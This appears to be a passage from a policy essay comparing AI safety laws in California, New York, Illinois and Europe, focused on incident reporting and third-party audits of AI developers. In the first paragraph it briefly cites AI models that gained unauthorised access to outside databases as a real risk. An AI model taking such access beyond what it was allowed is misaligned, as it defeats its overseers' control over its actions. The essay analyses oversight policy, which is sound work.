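*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and lets the government verify what they claim. Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They cite models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases as an example of a risk that used to be hypothetical. As the Australian case shows, SB 53 doesn't necessarily require a company to report that kind of event.

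They also identify choices that the statute leaves to its implementers, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The emails about the Australian inbox show that the sorting can matter as much as the deadline.

Supporters of outside audits expect different things from them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books, and says auditors need access to a developer's internal systems to confirm that the developer follows the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology agrees that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it warns that researchers still find it very hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about the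 main risks.

This disagreement is partly about information, and it shrinks once we separate two kinds of audit. In one, an auditor checks whether a company published a report on time or followed its own procedures, much as an accountant checks a ledger. In the other, an auditor judges whether a model is dangerous, and the Center's doubts apply more strongly to this kind. Illinois lawmakers required the first kind, which auditors already know how to do. Its error rates will probably be lower, but its results matter less to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

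Better auditors could narrow the gap. The Transparency Coalition describes two California laws from 2026, one that starts a process for setting audit standards and another that creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from working. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of how to license them. These measures could make it easier to know how far to trust the signals that audits produce elsewhere, but they produce no new signal about a model because they don't require any developer to be audited.

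Other disputes have little to do with how informative a regime is. Someone who prefers New York's law to the Illinois law can argue that a yearly audit costs too much, that an auditor might leak secrets, or that audits will encourage vaguer frameworks, but can't easily argue that New York will learn more. A preference for Europe's regime over the Illinois law, however, can reasonably rest on information alone, because each reveals things that the other doesn't.

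Lawmakers have already made some choices about cost and secrecy. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the expense of running their laws, and California, New York and Illinois all exempt smaller companies from most of the duties. Publishing incident reports and employee reports would give outside researchers more information, but California's legislature exempted them from public records because it found that publication might threaten public safety.

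The remaining dispute is over who should do the checking. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays its own auditor, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. In Europe, officials can request access to a model directly. Two evaluators with the same access and skill would have the same error rates whoever paid them, but the public might not believe both. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. People with enough expertise to judge these companies often go on to work for them or their regulators, and an audit rule has to account for that however much access it grants.
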